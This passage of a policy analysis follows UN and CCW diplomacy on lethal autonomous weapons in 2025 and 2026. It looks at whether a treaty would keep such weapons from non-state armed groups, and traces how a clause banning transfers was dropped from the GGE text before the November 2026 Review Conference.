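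Security Council resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, already requires every state to eliminate the supply of weapons of any kind to terrorists. A new treaty would therefore add less to the rules on deliberate supply to terrorists than its supporters might think. It could add more on criminal gangs, insurgents not labelled terrorists, and the details of storage and record-keeping.

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines shows how this can work. Its members may not produce or transfer mines, must destroy their stockpiles within four years, and must punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. They have since destroyed tens of millions of mines, which armed groups can no longer steal or buy. But the convention did not end the use of mines by such groups, because it did little to stop them from making their own. Fighters in Colombia and Afghanistan, for example, made mines from cheap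 and widely available materials.

The mine ban convention does not account for all of the reduction. According to the United Nations record, India and Egypt abstained on the annual resolution supporting it in November 2023, but both said they had stopped exporting mines. Egypt dated its moratorium to the 1980s, long before the convention. Russia voted against the resolution, and Israel, South Korea and the United States also abstained. Cuba said it could not give up mines while American hostility continued. The same states might well stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and several of them are leading developers of the technology.

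Autonomous weapons are also harder to eliminate than mines. An army that blows up a mine knows it is gone, but if it scraps an autonomous weapon, copies of the software may survive on a contractor's computer or with a former employee. Destroying stockpiles would still help where the hardware is difficult to make, but it would be of little use if a group lacked only the software.

The objection is weakest where a state arms a group on purpose, because the supplier is then a state, which a treaty can bind. At the same meeting, Egypt called intentional supply by states, including to terrorist and illegal armed groups, "the real main threat" in the arms trade. It complained that the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, does not prohibit this. Cuba made much the same complaint. Both countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, although neither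 had connected those rules with armed groups in its submission to Guterres. Their criticism suggests that a new treaty would need to ban transfers to unauthorised groups explicitly, rather than rely on a general duty to assess exports. Even then, a government that secretly arms a militia could refuse to join the treaty, or join and violate it.

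## The argument in New York and Geneva, 2025 and 2026

The informal consultations that the General Assembly had ordered took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. In an interview there, published in UN News' *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant* (2025), Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that autonomous weapons were becoming cheaper to develop, which raised concerns about proliferation among both states and non-state actors.

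Van Rooijen's point, like the 2015 open letter's, only partly supports a treaty, because limits on national stocks would do little to stop a militia that could afford to develop its own weapons. But a weapon that is cheap for a small country's army may still be too expensive or difficult for most armed groups.

She did not repeat the point in her formal speech to the delegates. *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* (Van Rooijen, 2025) shows that her task was to summarise what the ICRC, regional organisations, civil society, scientists and companies had written to Guterres, and few of them had discussed armed groups. She reported a fear that proliferation would destabilise regions and closed by warning of the "rapid proliferation of autonomous capabilities", without saying who might acquire them. She also repeated the ICRC's proposal for prohibitions and regulations.

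Guterres told the meeting in a message that there was "no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world". He repeated his argument for human control and accountability. UN News attributed the concern about non-state actors only to van Rooijen.

Her organisation, Stop Killer Robots, also said little about it. Its separate 2025 paper on military AI, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, listed unwanted escalation, a lower political threshold for using force, and arms races as risks to peace. It discussed harm to civilians and the reduction of people to data at length, but did not mention armed groups.

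### Drones and armed groups

Armed groups use drones. Guterres reported in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), that both state and non-state actors use uncrewed systems, meaning air, land or sea vehicles without a crew. He described a trend towards improvised drones, some adapted from commercial models. He also described loitering munitions, which wait in the air and then destroy themselves in the attack. An operator watching a video feed can choose the target for either kind of weapon, although many people associate loitering munitions with autonomy.

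There is much less evidence on autonomy. Guterres wrote that military AI was becoming more attractive to non-state actors because it is so versatile. But he named only states as users of the AI-enabled systems he listed as already tested or fielded. The list includes drones that navigate by themselves and drones that move in coordinated swarms, but neither ability amounts to selecting a target. In his sections on AI and uncrewed systems, he cited no case of an armed group using a weapon that chose its own target.

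He did identify a motive, though it does not show that armed groups can get autonomous drones. Jamming is leading developers to add more AI to drones, and groups that face jamming have the same reason to want autonomy.

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, and gave Ukraine as its example. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances" but not widely. Neither source identifies an armed group as the user.

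The Libyan case that Moldova raised in 2024 is an ambiguous precedent. The UN experts who investigated it described weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that the weapons had selected their own targets. The forces that used them were fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government. Militias made up much of those forces, so the use is hard to classify as state or non-state, but the case does not show that the weapons passed from a state to its enemies.

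Loose use of the term "autonomous weapons" makes the evidence that non-state actors have them look stronger than it is. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) describes the growing deployment of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. A reader could easily conclude that African rebels already have autonomous weapons, but human pilots fly most of the drones in such wars.

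The lack of a confirmed case is also less reassuring than it might seem, because an armed group could use an autonomous weapon well before anyone proved it. Two drones can look identical from the ground even if a person chose one's target and software chose the other's. Investigators might need the drone's software or a recording of its communications to tell them apart, and an attack often destroys both.

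Governments already have some international commitments on drones and terrorists outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Guterres listed Security Council resolution 2370 of 2017, the Delhi Declaration and the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles as efforts to keep drones and their parts from illegal armed groups, terrorists and other unauthorised recipients. These apply to drones in general, so they presumably cover drones that select their own targets. But the declaration and the principles are not binding, and a treaty could still add legal obligations.

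### The General Assembly's wording

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee approved the draft of what became General Assembly resolution 80/57. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reports 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The text keeps the previous year's concern about proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", at the end of a long list of dangers that also includes an arms race, humanitarian crises, miscalculation and escalation.

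Austria put the draft forward with 30 co-sponsors. Eleven governments had argued for new rules and warned about armed groups in their 2024 submissions, and eight of them sponsored the draft: Austria, Costa Rica, Honduras, Moldova, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. Fiji, Pakistan and Serbia did not. The states most worried about armed groups were therefore well placed to keep the phrase in the text, and perhaps to ask for more.

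The Assembly's main request was that CCW members use the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution encouraged "further exchanges" but did not order another round of consultations like the one in May, which 96 states had attended. This omission disappointed Stop Killer Robots and left states that wanted to discuss armed groups with no new meeting in New York at which to do so.

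In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. It had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Like the 2023 total, this number does not measure concern about armed groups.

### How a ban on transfers disappeared

The GGE had meanwhile been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. By September 2025, 42 states considered it ready for the next stage. In their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), they called the text in its current form "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" of the group.

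The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained one clause that could have reduced the supply of weapons to armed groups. It said states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. States could keep, acquire or transfer only the minimum number they needed for training and developing countermeasures, and had to destroy them afterwards. The clause did not mention non-state actors, but it would have covered transfers to them because it did not limit the ban to particular recipients.

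The clause did not cover weapons that armies could use lawfully. The draft did not require states to guard depots of these weapons, record stocks, report thefts, check buyers or protect software against hacking. Its measures for the whole life of a weapon were legal reviews, human judgement and control, testing, training, and steps against bias in the data and operators' excessive trust in machines. The draft was weaker here than the 2019 guiding principles, under which states should at least consider physical security, hacking and the risk that terrorist groups might acquire the weapons.

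The draft addressed armed groups as users of weapons. It restated that humanitarian law binds "parties to armed conflict and individuals" as well as states, and it would have required governments to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction. A government might have had to prosecute a militia member for attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon, but not necessarily for owning one. The draft also recommended ways to deactivate or destroy the weapons, much like those the ICRC had proposed. These might have made some captured weapons useless.

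Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at an online meeting on 28 January criticised the clause on manufacture and transfer for a different reason. They called its exception for training and countermeasures a loophole. In den Bosch replied that he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Others objected that the Convention prohibits a set of weapons, whereas his draft would let states keep weapons that humanitarian law already prohibits. One participant added that he had left out the Convention's reporting and transparency duties, and wanted him to remove the paragraph.

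A government that never has to declare its training stock can more easily hide a theft from it, or fail to notice one. In Acheson's account, however, the critics did not mention theft or armed groups. One delegation asked for oversight of supply chains, but its reason was that choices in design and development affect whether a weapon complies with the law.

In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacture on 3 September 2026, the day before the talks ended. It was almost certainly a later version of the December clause, since Austria described it as covering "manufacturing and other issues". In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that he removed it because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which implied treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations states already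 have. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations.

He did not name the delegations that objected. By his account, they objected to the legal form of the paragraph, and he mentioned no argument about whether the weapons might spread. The ban on transfers therefore seems to have been lost in the wider dispute over a treaty, which was not about the danger from armed groups.

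Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, but neither threatened to block the report over it. Brazil described the revised text as a "landing zone" and expected later work to solve the problem. Armenia came closest to the argument about armed groups. It said it would have welcomed language on the risks of transfer and "possible diversion" of autonomous systems, and asked for more work on those risks. It did not say whether it meant armed groups or other states.

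States adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements a week later for the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law and related prohibitions, human judgement and control, risk mitigation measures, and accountability. He did not mention transfers, protection against theft or hacking, or acquisition by non-state actors. Austria was still complaining about "important paragraphs deleted", so states probably did not restore the ban on transfers before adopting the report.

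The agreed description of autonomous weapons could still be useful for later rules on transfers. In den Bosch explained on 4 September, in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, that the description depends on what a system can do. States had considered and rejected wording based on a system's design purpose or main function. The focus on capability suits export officials, who need technical criteria, but it would help them less when ordinary drones and software are exported separately.

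Some states held that even the elements that survived created no new duties. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text referred only to obligations each state already had. It also insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that the report should not restrict legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

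Supporters of a treaty entered the Review Conference with a case based on humanitarian law, ethics and urgency. In August 2026 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric of the ICRC had renewed their joint appeal for binding rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning of a "moral red line". Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year and use it to prohibit weapons that target people. Its August paper did not list the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups among its reasons for a treaty.

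Human Rights Watch took a similar position at the GGE on 1 September. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep the rules on human control, limits on the scale and area of operations, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. She also wanted references to human rights law and a prohibition on weapons that target people, but was willing to leave these for later negotiations. She did not mention armed groups or transfers.

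Governments argued in much the same way at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria, South Africa and Panama called for a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments. Austria spoke of the weapons' "fundamental impact on peace and security" but did not connect this with armed groups, which the other three did not mention either.

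Russia repeated that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of detailed legal and technical work, with voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply humanitarian law. India also wanted time to deliberate, and proposed that governments compare how they put the guiding principles and the newly agreed elements into practice. That comparison could include the principle on terrorist acquisition, though India did not mention it. None of the three replied to the argument about armed groups, and the treaty's supporters at the meeting had given them little reason to.

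At the conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

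Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. On the last night, diplomats argued over a few words until after four on Saturday morning. States gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate" a possible instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called this a significant achievement. Van Rooijen said that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

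Neither the Reuters nor the Associated Press report describes anyone using the argument about non-state actors at the conference. A delegate may well have mentioned it in a week of speeches, but it seems to have had little effect on the result. States disagreed over whether new rules should be binding and how soon to write them. Russia had accepted in 2024 that states should keep autonomous weapons from non-state actors, and it still opposed a treaty, so another warning about terrorists was unlikely to change its position.

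The consensus rule also limited what any argument could achieve. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had pointed to a way around the rule in article 8 of the CCW. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the members (at least 65 of the 128) agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. States outside the CCW can also take part. In September, Panama had called this route worth exploring.
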